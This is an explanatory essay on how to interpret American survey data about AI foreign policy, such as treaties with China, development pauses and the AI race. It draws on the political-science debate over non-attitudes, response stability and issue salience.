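# Low salience and non-attitudes in public opinion on AI foreign policy

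## What does it mean to have an opinion on AI treaties and races?

Public opinion on AI foreign policy is what ordinary people think their country should do about artificial intelligence (AI) in its dealings with other countries, whether that means signing agreements that limit it, slowing it down, or trying to build it faster than a rival. Researchers learn about this opinion almost entirely from surveys. Most are American, and in those the rival is usually China.

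Americans' survey answers about AI are hard to reconcile. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the whole sample answered both questions, at least 59 percent gave both answers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, puts the share of adults who held that view in September 2026 at 64 percent. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, found that a majority favored cooperation and engagement with China in general. An older survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), a research institute, found that Americans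 saw room for cooperation with China on some problems of governing AI.

A person could consistently hold all of these views. An agreement that slowed both countries equally, for instance, would buy time for safety work while preserving an American lead. Many respondents may have something like that in mind. But the same percentages could also appear if most people had never thought about the matter and reacted to whichever attractive word came up, such as "safety" in one question and "ahead" in the next. The difference matters politically because a government that signs a treaty based on unconsidered answers may find little support for it once opponents start to campaign.

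### Four kinds of question

Some pollsters ask about a treaty or other joint limits on AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Broadly Favorable to Participating in International Agreements* describes a 2023 question about a hypothetical agreement "placing limits on the use of artificial intelligence" by armed forces.

Some poll questions concern a pause or slowdown. One answer option in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was that AI companies in the United States should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated".

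Other questions are about the importance of leading in AI. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports how important people think it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence".

Finally, some researchers ask about spending to stay ahead in AI, or test arguments for it. In an experiment in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some respondents read a short news article arguing that the US should "invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China".

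The first two kinds of question do not necessarily measure support for restraint (any deliberate slowing, limiting or pausing of AI development, by one state alone or by agreement), nor do the last two necessarily measure opposition to it. The Chicago Council's item concerns what armed forces may do with AI, so someone could favour it and still reject every limit on development. Leadership is a goal, and Pew's wording mentions no downside to it, while a pause is a means, and questions about it may or may not mention a downside. A question that names a downside of the policy, such as falling behind China, is a trade-off question. Gallup's item on safety rules is a mild example, since the downside it names is slower development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a harsher Politico item on whether it is acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall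 behind" to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity.

### Attitudes, non-attitudes and salience

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something that a person holds from one occasion to the next. In their review of the survey literature, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about a thing from how they feel about it and how they act towards it, and warn that none of these translates directly into the others. AI surveys mostly measure what people think. In the review's database of studies from 2014 to 2023, 88 percent of questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 4 percent with emotions and 7 percent with behaviour. A respondent who ticks "support" for a treaty has therefore told the pollster little about whether they have any feelings about it or whether it would affect their vote.

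A non-attitude, a term that goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, is a survey answer given by someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. People give such answers without being dishonest, because the form of the question implies that a reasonable adult would have an answer. Their answers are not necessarily random. People draw on considerations, which are any reasons or feelings that incline them toward one side, and the quickest source of these is often the question itself.

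Answers from people who have no real opinion can badly distort a poll's total. Suppose that 40 people in a sample of 100 hold real opinions on a treaty, 20 for and 20 against. The other 60 have never thought about it, but three quarters of them say "yes" to a pleasant-sounding question. The poll then records 65 percent support, although the people with opinions are evenly split. A less pleasant wording could produce a majority against the treaty without changing anyone's mind.

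Salience is how much people think about an issue and how heavily they weigh it against other issues. People can hold an attitude on an issue that isn't salient to them, as when someone firmly opposes an AI arms race but rarely thinks about it and votes based on grocery prices. Low salience makes non-attitudes more likely, because people who seldom think about a subject have had few chances to form a view, but it doesn't prove that any particular answer is a non-attitude.

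### No opinion, a weak opinion, and two opinions at once

Poll answers would shift if the public had no opinion, which is what commentators who notice the shifts tend to conclude. Answers would also shift under two other conditions, which have different consequences for policy.

Someone with no opinion on an AI agreement with China leans neither for nor against it. Someone with a weak opinion leans one way, from a general sense that treaties are good or that China cheats, but has few reasons for this view and would give it up easily. A torn person may have thought about the matter a good deal. They fear both uncontrolled AI and a China with better AI, and their answer depends on which fear is stronger at the time. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people in the United States and Britain hold "mixed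 or even inconsistent views" of AI, which could mean that they are either confused or torn.

Treaty designers could address a torn voter's specific worries, for example by including inspections that would catch Chinese cheating. A voter with no opinion has no such worries, and will probably adopt the position of a party or a trusted politician if the issue becomes prominent.

Asking about each side of an issue separately can reveal respondents who are torn. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland survey, people read a briefing and then rated arguments for and against each proposal one at a time, so the same person could call both sides convincing. Because respondents were briefed first, their final answers are evidence of what people conclude after a briefing, and much weaker evidence of what they thought before it.

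### How the surveys work

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. AP-NORC (the Associated Press's polling partnership with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago) and Pew draw respondents from standing panels recruited this way. An opt-in web sample consists of volunteers. YouGov (2026) drew 1,559 adult citizens from its own opt-in panel for a July poll, and the Program for Public Consultation bought its 1,202 respondents from several commercial panels.

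Pollsters then weight such samples, counting some people more than others, until the sample matches the population on traits like age, education and party. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollsters didn't measure. People who volunteer for online surveys may well follow technology news more closely than other people of the same age and education, which matters here because the question is how much attention the public pays to this subject. Among the 112 studies for which Dreksler, Law and colleagues had information on sampling, only 18 percent used probability samples. Another 43 percent recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

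The margin of error describes how far a sample's percentage may differ from the population's by chance. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,140 people and an even split, this gives 2.1 points. Labow reports 2.9 for the AP-NORC poll of that size, because weighting and the panel's design leave it about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. Comparisons have larger margins. Two separate polls this precise must differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two halves of a single poll by nearly 6. The formula doesn't strictly apply to opt-in samples, since nobody knows each person's chance of selection, and a margin published for one depends on the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers representative of the population.

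A bigger sample doesn't reduce the share of non-attitudes. If a pollster interviewed every adult in the country, the margin of error would fall to zero, but the same share of answers would be improvised.

To test whether wording matters, researchers run a split-sample experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different versions of a question. Because the halves are random, a gap larger than the margin of error can be attributed to the wording. The Centre for the Governance of AI likewise assigned people at random to different arguments about an arms race. Some surveys divide the sample without running an experiment. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), one half answered the questions on China and the other half rated reasons for staying in NATO. This shortens the interview but doesn't test the effect of wording.

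Stable poll totals can hide changes in individual opinion. In a repeated cross-section, pollsters put the same question to a fresh sample each time. Suppose 60 percent favour a treaty in spring and 60 percent favour it in autumn. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 40 people in every 100 went from yes to no and another 40 went from no to yes, so that four fifths of the public switched sides. Only a true panel, in which the same people answer the same question at least twice, can distinguish these cases. Pew's respondents all belong to a standing "panel", but a single Pew poll is still one snapshot. Comparing two sets of totals is not enough either. The totals that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) published for February–March and June–July would look the same whether or not the same people had replied.

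The wording of the question must also stay the same. In May 2024 the Reagan Institute asked how concerned people were about Chinese development of AI capabilities. A year later it asked about China developing AI more advanced than America's. A difference in the answers could be due to events or to the new wording.

### Why AI foreign policy is a hard case

People can judge some policies from experience, because they know what petrol costs and how long they waited at the clinic. They have much less experience of foreign policy, and AI adds a technology that is hard to define. Dreksler, Law and colleagues point out that "AI" may mean a chatbot, a self-driving car or facial recognition, that experts disagree about what counts as AI, and that the technology changes between surveys. They also find that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI instead of measuring their familiarity.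 As late as June 2025, Smeltz and El Baz, in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, described Americans as still forming their views.

Another difficulty with the treaty questions is that most of the treaties do not exist. The Chicago Council asked about a military AI agreement in the same survey as the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose signatories and requirements anyone can look up. The AI agreement had no text, list of parties or terms of verification, so each respondent had to imagine them. One may have pictured inspectors in Chinese data centres, and another a promise that only America would keep. If both said yes, they endorsed different things, and a real draft would probably lose the support of one of them.

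This may be changing. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, by October 2026, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was resisting one, arguing that it would give China an advantage. A public dispute like this gives people arguments to adopt and sides to take. For that reason alone, survey answers from 2026 may deserve more weight than answers from 2018.

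### Signs of a real opinion

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a respondent had an opinion before the interview, but they can check for signs of one. The person should have paid some attention to the subject and should still answer when offered an explicit no-opinion option, such as "not sure". The answer should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should not collapse at the first counterargument. It should also be much the same some months later, which survey researchers call response stability. And it should fit the person's predispositions, which are general values or outlooks, such as distrust of China or support for international cooperation, from which specific answers can follow.

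The different states of mind would show up roughly like this:

| State of mind | Offered "not sure" | Given a new wording or a counterargument | Asked again months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Often takes it | Follows the cue in the question | Changes often, much as chance would have it |
| Weak opinion | Usually answers | Gives way to a modest push | Mostly repeats the answer |
| Torn | Could do either | Moves toward whichever fear the question raises | May change with the news |
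| Firm opinion | Answers | Moves little | Repeats the answer |

People with no opinion and people who are torn look alike in much of this table, so a large wording effect or a high rate of switching does not by itself show that the public has no opinion. Resistance to counterarguments is also an ambiguous sign, because a thoughtful person who hears a good new reason should shift their view.

Fit with values also complicates the definition of a non-attitude. A woman might have distrusted the Chinese government for thirty years without ever considering an AI treaty. If a pollster asks her about one with China, she opposes it within seconds, and she would give the same answer next year. Under the strict definition, her first answer is a non-attitude because she had no view of the treaty until the pollster mentioned it, yet a politician could predict that answer with some confidence.

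## If answers are unstable, is there no opinion behind them?

The argument that many survey answers are non-attitudes rests largely on one American panel. University of Michigan researchers interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked the same policy questions each time. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have repeated their answers, although nobody had asked them twice.

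Political scientists usually measure this kind of stability with a correlation, which is 1 if people's first answers predict their second answers perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the dispute, puts the correlations for the panel's policy questions at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 over two years. The same people's party loyalties were much steadier. The policy questions with the highest correlations were on school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans, and foreign policy questions tended to have lower ones. A question on whether the country "would be better off if we just stayed home" ranked in the middle, and questions on economic aid and keeping soldiers overseas ranked near the bottom. Converse thought that answers were less stable on subjects further from people's own experience.

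People's answers in 1956 and 1958 were equally good predictors of their answers in 1960. If genuine changes of mind had caused the low correlations, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors, because people had four years to change their minds instead of two. The totals for and against each policy also hardly moved, so any changes of mind in one direction must have almost exactly offset those in the other.

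### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

Converse found only two explanations that fitted this pattern. One required people to remember their last answer and deliberately give the opposite one two years later, which he dismissed as nonsensical. In the other, which became known as the black-and-white model, some people have a fixed opinion on the question and give the same answer every time, while the rest answer at random. Nobody in the model changes their mind or leans only slightly to one side.

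Converse tested the model on a question about whether private business, and not the government, should take care of "things like electric power and housing". This was abstract enough for many people to have no view, and little happened between 1956 and 1960 that would have changed the minds of those who did. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the correlation between switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. Those who stayed on the same side would be a mixture of people with fixed opinions and random answerers who happened to repeat themselves. From the overall correlation of 0.24, Converse calculated that the correlation for this second group should be 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for those who stayed on the same side.

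The other questions fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had real opinions on power and housing, and that there was no clear majority with a real opinion on any of the eight questions he examined. Yet the interviewers had told people that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on everything. The title of Converse's 1970 follow-up, *Attitudes and Non-Attitudes*, includes the name of the idea.

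People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave answers on it that were almost as stable as party loyalties. Converse concluded that the questions worked well enough for anyone who already cared about the subject.

### Are the questions to blame?

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, reexamined the same panel and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes. They argued that a person's attitude can stay the same while their answers vary around it. Someone mildly sympathetic to foreign aid might say "agree" one day and "disagree" another because of their mood, a recent conversation, or difficulty telling which option is closer to their view. Pierce and Rose also pointed out that random answers should split evenly between the options, and the actual answers did not. According to Smith, Converse responded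 that people with no opinion may prefer "yes" to "no" and still be choosing without regard to the issue.

Converse (1974), in *Comment*, also disputed Pierce and Rose's statistics. They had reported 99 percent for the power and housing question, which most readers would take to be the square of the correlation between two interviews. The true square was about 10 percent. He also objected that they had tested his model on questions where opinions really had changed, although the model assumes no such change. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, rejected Converse's conclusions but called this reply powerful. But if Converse may set aside the questions that fit badly on the grounds that opinion was changing, only one question directly supports his model.

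Achen made the more influential case against Converse. He estimated that nearly all of the instability came from vagueness in the questions and answer options. For example, a man who wants private power companies and public housing has clear opinions on both, but no good way to answer a single question about power and housing. He may say "agree" after paying an electricity bill and "disagree" when his daughter is looking for a flat.

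If answers were unstable because people had no opinions, those who know and care little about politics should have been much less consistent than the rest. Achen found only slight differences. Smith reanalysed the panel and reached essentially the same result, but found mixed results in other panels. General interest in politics may be the wrong measure, since someone can ignore elections and care intensely about one issue. When researchers asked people how important a particular issue was to them, those who thought it important gave more stable answers.

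Smith also tested whether switchers' views on power and housing were related to their other views, which they should not have been if switchers answered at random. Among people who stayed on one side, the average association between this question and others on domestic policy was above 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Among switchers it was about 0.1, close to what Converse would have expected. Across all the questions, however, the political scientist Robert Erikson had found averages of 0.60 for consistent people and 0.29 for switchers, and the switchers' figure is far too high for random answers. The black-and-white model may be nearly right for the power and housing question, the most abstract in the set, and wrong for most of the others.

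### The same numbers fit both accounts

Suppose a yes/no question splits the public evenly, the same people answer it three times, and the correlation between every pair of interviews is 0.3. Then 65 percent of people repeat their answer from one interview to the next, the same as Converse's 13 in 20.

Under Converse's model, 30 percent of the public have fixed views and 70 percent answer as if tossing a coin. If 20 people are asked the same question twice, the six with fixed views repeat their answer and seven of the other 14 repeat theirs by chance, so 13 people give the same answer both times.

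Someone who blames measurement error would start from reliability, the share of variation in answers that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error. The simplest version of the calculation goes back to the sociologist David Heise, and Achen's own model differs from it in some details. It assumes that reliability is the same in every interview, that the errors in one interview are unrelated to those in another, and that any change in true opinion between the first and third interviews is the product of the changes in between. Let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the correlations between people's true opinions in successive interviews. The correlations that the researcher observes are then:

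*r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃ = 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 0.3

Dividing *r*₁₂ by the reliability gives *s*₁₂ = 1, and *s*₂₃ is also 1. On this account, everybody has an opinion and nobody's opinion changed. The question is bad, and about 23 percent of the time people give the answer that doesn't match their view.

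Besides the same correlations, both accounts imply that 47.5 percent of people give the same answer all three times, and identical shares for every other sequence of answers. Converse's test doesn't separate them here either, because under both, the correlation between the second and third answers is zero among people who switched between the first and second, and 0.46 among those who didn't. His own test distinguished strong from weak agreement, which may have made it more demanding, but the close match he found between prediction and result is still weaker evidence than it looks.

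The reliability formula has a similar weakness. It uses three observed correlations to calculate three unknown quantities, so it will nearly always produce an answer, even if its assumptions are false. A fourth interview would help a little. In this example, Converse's model, in which 30 percent of the public have an opinion, implies that 38.8 percent of people would give the same answer all four times. The measurement-error model, in which everyone has an opinion, implies 36.1 percent. A researcher would need a large sample to detect that difference.

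### Several reasons, one answer

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, dropped Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person with an opinion has a single fixed one. Their theory has three axioms. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. They answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently.

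If a woman has six considerations in favour of a treaty and four against, and answers from one drawn at random, she says "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent. The chance that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Converse would have had trouble telling her from someone tossing a coin, even though she leans toward the treaty and has reasons for it. If the whole country were like her, every poll would show about 60 percent support, and 48 percent of people would change their answer between one poll and the next.

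Someone whose considerations lean more heavily one way gives more stable answers. With eight in favour and two against, the chance of a repeated answer is 68 percent. Thinking of more considerations also makes answers more stable. If both people drew three at a time and went with the majority, the woman with the six-to-four mix would repeat her answer 56 percent of the time and the person with the eight-to-two mix 88 percent. Zaller and Feldman therefore expected people who follow politics to give more stable answers, because more considerations come to mind when they answer.

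The correlations alone cannot show that this theory is better than Achen's. Half the public might have about 77 percent of their considerations on one side, and the other half 77 percent on the other. If people answered each time from one consideration drawn at random, their answers would have the same correlations of 0.3 as in the earlier example. Each "error" would be a real reason that happened to come to mind. Researchers can find out whether people have such reasons only by asking them.

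Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked 457 people in May, and 360 of them again in June, about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Some respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Others had to talk about both sides before answering. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

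Between 36 and 48 percent of the people who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. About 75 percent of those who had to think before answering did. People who showed conflict were also more likely to change their answers. In the first group, those whose remarks all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87 to 96 percent of the time. Those whose remarks were evenly balanced repeated theirs 50 to 59 percent of the time, although there were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue.

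These results suggest, but don't show, that shifting considerations cause the switching. People who have just given an answer tend to defend it. If they give the opposite answer a month later and defend that one too, their remarks across the two interviews will look balanced whatever made them switch. In the same study, conflict within a single interview hardly predicted switching. Zaller and Feldman took this to mean that people are often unaware of their own conflict, because one way of seeing the issue blocks out the other. If they are right, a pollster who interviews people only once will miss many of those who are torn.

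The theory clearly failed in one prediction, that making people stop and think before answering would bring more considerations to mind and produce steadier answers. Among those who knew little about politics, the answers became less steady. Part of the reason may be that people who weren't made to stop and think could say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, 38 percent of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent of the stop-and-think group, so many people in the stop-and-think group may have answered despite having nothing to say. That would fit Converse's view better than his critics'.

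Foreign policy supplied some of the best examples of answers that depend on what people have just been thinking about. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure rose to 73 percent. Zaller and Feldman also reproduce a 1980 panel question on whether to try hard to get along with Russia or be tougher. Nearly a quarter of the people who took a side in both January and June had changed sides. Some may have had good reason, since the January interviews came just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish a real change of mind from a random change in answers.

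### Knowing which positions go together

Converse had suggested that answers might also be stable when people know which positions politicians package together. Someone who knows the packages can guess a candidate's view on health insurance from the candidate's view on taxes, but many voters never learn them. Freeder, Lenz and Turney tested this idea in 2019 in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, using American panels from the 1970s and 1990s, British panels from 1992 to 2001, and one of their own from 2015–16. All the panels had asked people for their own position on an issue and for the positions of the parties or candidates. People counted as knowing the positions on an issue if they placed the left-wing party or candidate to the left of the right-wing one in both interviews.

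They combined several economic questions into a single score for each person, because averaging cancels out some of the random error in individual answers. If vague questions were the main problem, these scores should have been stable for nearly everyone. On the four-question scales, the average correlation between interviews was 0.82 among people who placed the parties correctly on all four questions and 0.34 among people who placed them correctly on none. Adding more questions did little to stabilize the second group's scores. General political knowledge made less difference than knowing the parties' positions, which may explain why earlier researchers, who mostly relied on general measures, got mixed results.

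The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it, so the result is hard to attribute to some people being older, better educated or more careful with surveys. Freeder and colleagues also cite studies by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi that interviewed the same people four times. The results of those studies fit Converse's and Zaller's accounts better than an explanation based on measurement error.

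On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it also had unstable opinions. Freeder and colleagues conclude that the people with stable opinions are mainly those who know and share their side's position, a group they estimate at 20 to 40 percent of the American public on a typical issue. On abortion, marijuana and busing to desegregate schools, however, many people held fairly steady views without guidance from a party.

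Their evidence against the measurement-error account is strong, but two of the results call for caution. A combined score can make firm but unusual opinions look unstable. Someone who always wants higher taxes on the rich and never wants public health insurance scores near the middle of the scale, where small changes in answers matter more. The results for single questions remove much of this concern, because people who knew the parties' positions were steadier on every one. The finding about people who disagree with their party is more doubtful. A loyal Republican who picks the wrong option by mistake in the first interview will appear to disagree with the party, and then to change their mind when they answer correctly in the second. Such errors could explain some of the difference between those who agree with their party and those who disagree.

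Freeder and colleagues leave open whether people choose a party because of an issue they care about or adopt whatever position their party takes. Both kinds of people will repeat their answers next year, but only the first kind would keep them if the party changed its position.

### What to expect from an AI treaty question

A pollster could ask the same Americans in January, June and December whether the United States should sign a treaty with China limiting the most powerful AI systems. That subject is at least as remote from daily life as electric power policy was in 1956. If Converse was right, perhaps a fifth of the public or fewer would have a fixed opinion, and most of them would be people who had already brought up AI without prompting. Everyone else would answer at random, and the January answers would predict the December answers as well as the June answers did. Clearer wording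 wouldn't help much, because in his view such people have no opinion on the subject, however the question is worded.

Random answers could still look stable if most people liked the sound of the treaty. Suppose nobody had an opinion but everyone had an 80 percent chance of saying "yes". Then 68 percent would repeat their answer in the next interview, a higher rate than Converse found on his typical question. But the correlation between interviews would be zero, so when a poll has a large majority on one side, the correlation is a better guide than the repeat rate to whether people have opinions.

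If Achen was right, answers are unstable because the question leaves out details, such as who would inspect Chinese data centres and what would happen if China cheated. Adding these details should make answers steadier, both among people who follow the news about AI and among those who ignore it. Averaging each person's answers to several questions about the treaty should also reveal stable opinions in nearly everyone.

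On Zaller and Feldman's theory, people's answers would depend heavily on what they had recently heard. A respondent asked about an AI treaty might think of an AI accident in January and say "yes", then think of a new Chinese model in June and say "no". People who follow AI closely would have more considerations to average, but their answers wouldn't necessarily be steadier, since many may have nearly as many reasons against a treaty as for it. Zaller later accepted that a fuller version of the theory accounts for opinions that follow political leaders but not for others that are harder to shape. Fear of AI may be one of those harder-to-shape opinions.

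Freeder and colleagues' findings suggest a problem specific to new issues. Voters cannot learn their party's side before the party has taken one, and the parties' positions on AI treaties are still unsettled. President Trump's resistance to a slowdown gives Republicans a position to follow, but the estimate that 20 to 40 percent hold stable views comes from issues like taxes and welfare, on which the parties have long been divided. The share with stable views on an AI treaty is therefore probably lower for now, unless the issue resembles abortion more than taxes. If the parties do divide over a treaty, answers should become more stable as partisans learn their party's position, and some people who now say "yes" would settle on "no".

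## How much do people know and care about AI as a foreign-policy issue?

Most Americans have heard of AI, but they may not know which country is ahead in developing it, and those who do may still care more about everyday concerns such as rent. Surveys therefore give very different impressions of the public depending on whether they measure awareness, knowledge or priority.

### Hearing about AI

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers the first of two surveys the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran that year. Of the 1,330 adult citizens interviewed in February and March, 78 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67 percent had used it at least a few times in the past month.

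These figures cover AI of every sort. A student can get help with an essay from a chatbot without learning anything about limits on chip exports or talks with Beijing. On the survey item that touched on foreign policy, only 5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on relations between the United States and China, the lowest figure for the seven areas in the survey, compared with 57 percent for medical research. But that pessimism doesn't require any knowledge of AI, since someone who thinks relations are bad might say the same about any new technology.

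### Which country is ahead?

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Three times as many chose China as chose the United States, and a third were not sure.

| Percent of each group | US ahead | China ahead | About equal | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12 | 36 | 18 | 33 |
| Men | 18 | 31 | 22 | 29 |
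| Women | 7 | 41 | 14 | 37 |
| Use AI chatbots | 16 | 36 | 20 | 28 |
| Do not use them | 9 | 36 | 16 | 38 |

Chatbot users were less likely than non-users to be unsure which country was ahead in AI, but just as likely to say it was China. Among only those who gave an answer, 50 percent of users and 59 percent of non-users said China. More than a quarter of users didn't know which country was ahead, so people learn only a little about the international contest from using the technology.

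The question is an imperfect test of knowledge. American companies have generally made the most capable models, so people who chose China with models in mind were probably wrong, but someone thinking of robots or factories could defend that answer. Some of those who picked a country were presumably guessing.

Beliefs about whether the United States or China leads in AI affect how Americans would see an AI treaty. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve any American lead, but only 12 percent of Americans think there is one. To the 36 percent who think China is ahead, the same agreement might look like a commitment to stay behind. Survey questions about "staying ahead" of China presuppose a lead that most respondents don't believe exists.

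Many people are also unsure how the parties differ on AI, and voters who don't know their party's position tend to have less stable opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24 percent said she would have done about the same, more than in any other area. Even so, 73 percent of Democrats thought she would have done better, compared with only 8 percent of Republicans. People can answer out of party loyalty even when they don't know what either politician would do.

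Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters for the news outlet, found that 22 percent were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with only 3 percent for his handling of foreign policy. The same share was unsure about AI as about Trump's intervention to get an American soccer player's World Cup suspension lifted.

### Choosing AI over other problems

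An open-ended question is the most demanding test of priority. Every month Gallup asks Americans by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the July 2026 results, fewer than half a percent named the advancement of computers or technology, or at most about six of the 1,200 people in the sample, and fewer than half a percent named China (Gallup, 2026). Gallup has no category for AI alone, and some people worried about AI may have said "jobs", but unemployment and jobs together came to only 1 percent.

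Neither technology nor China had received more than 1 percent in any month since January. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters a similar open question in October. The pollsters sorted the answers into categories such as inflation and immigration. There was no category for AI, and only 2 percent of answers fell under "other". Responses abroad seem similar. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries and areas, found that people most often name problems with the economy, work, government and safety.

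An open-ended question may miss people who would have chosen AI if they had thought of it. Puck's pollsters included AI in a list of issues, but only 2 percent of respondents chose it as the country's biggest issue and another 2 percent as the second biggest. By comparison, 45 percent chose cost of living as the biggest or second-biggest issue, and 30 percent chose political corruption.

Hardly anyone names AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, but that doesn't necessarily mean very few people have real opinions about it. Converse found that people who raised an issue unprompted gave stable answers about it. Gallup's question is a much stricter test, because Converse's respondents could raise an issue anywhere in a long interview and didn't have to call it the most important problem.

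An issue can rank low even when many people hold steady views on it. Abortion is one of the few issues on which many people hold such views without guidance from a party, yet only 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named it in July, and 2 percent of Puck's put it first or second. But Americans have argued about abortion for decades and have had far less time to form views on AI treaties.

### Why importance ratings run higher

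When pollsters ask about issues one at a time, far more people call AI important. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October AP-NORC poll in which 35 percent said AI was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy and 64 percent for the war with Iran. The AI figure probably covers only registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives slightly lower figures for the economy and the war among all adults.

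Importance ratings run high because respondents don't have to choose between issues. A voter can call the economy, health care, schools and AI all very important. The question also brings AI to mind, so a person who hasn't thought about it all month now has a reason to worry about it. Answering "not important" can also sound careless when the subject is something like safety.

A poll on other issues shows the effect. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of registered voters who called each of six issues very important to their vote: 84 percent for the economy, 73 for the future of democracy, 68 for health care, 62 for education, 59 for immigration and 57 for foreign policy. These shares add up to 403 percent, so the average voter called about four of the six very important. Gallup's respondents could also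 name more than one problem, but in July they gave only about 1.3 answers each. Two percent mentioned foreign policy, and adding every category to do with war, terrorism, national security and other countries gives about 10 percent.

The same thing happens with AI:

| What people had to do | Poll | Share choosing AI or an AI goal |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, without a list | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 0.5% (all technology) |
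| Pick the two biggest issues from a list | Puck, July 2026 | 4% |
| Say whether AI is among the most important issues for their vote | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% |
| Rate how important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | About 80% |

The samples, dates and topics differ, and someone could support keeping AI under human control without caring much about AI as an issue. But none of these differences seems large enough to explain a range from almost nobody to four in five.

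Ratings are more informative when compared with one another. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the September poll called human control extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Since people rated all these goals on the same scale, the gap of more than 30 points between human control and competing with China probably reflects a real difference in the two goals' appeal. It doesn't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose. Few people favour losing control of AI, but some object to competing with China, including one respondent, a science teacher in Utah, who told reporters that China's behaviour was a poor reason for America to do the same.

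Survey results also depend on the answer options and how they are combined. Pew's June survey found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) splits that into 22 percent who chose "extremely" and 21 percent who chose "very", and shows another 34 percent who chose "somewhat". A headline could therefore accurately put the share who consider it important at 22, 43 or 77 percent, depending on which answers are counted. The 77 percent figure is close to the 79 percent in Gallup's survey who said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries.

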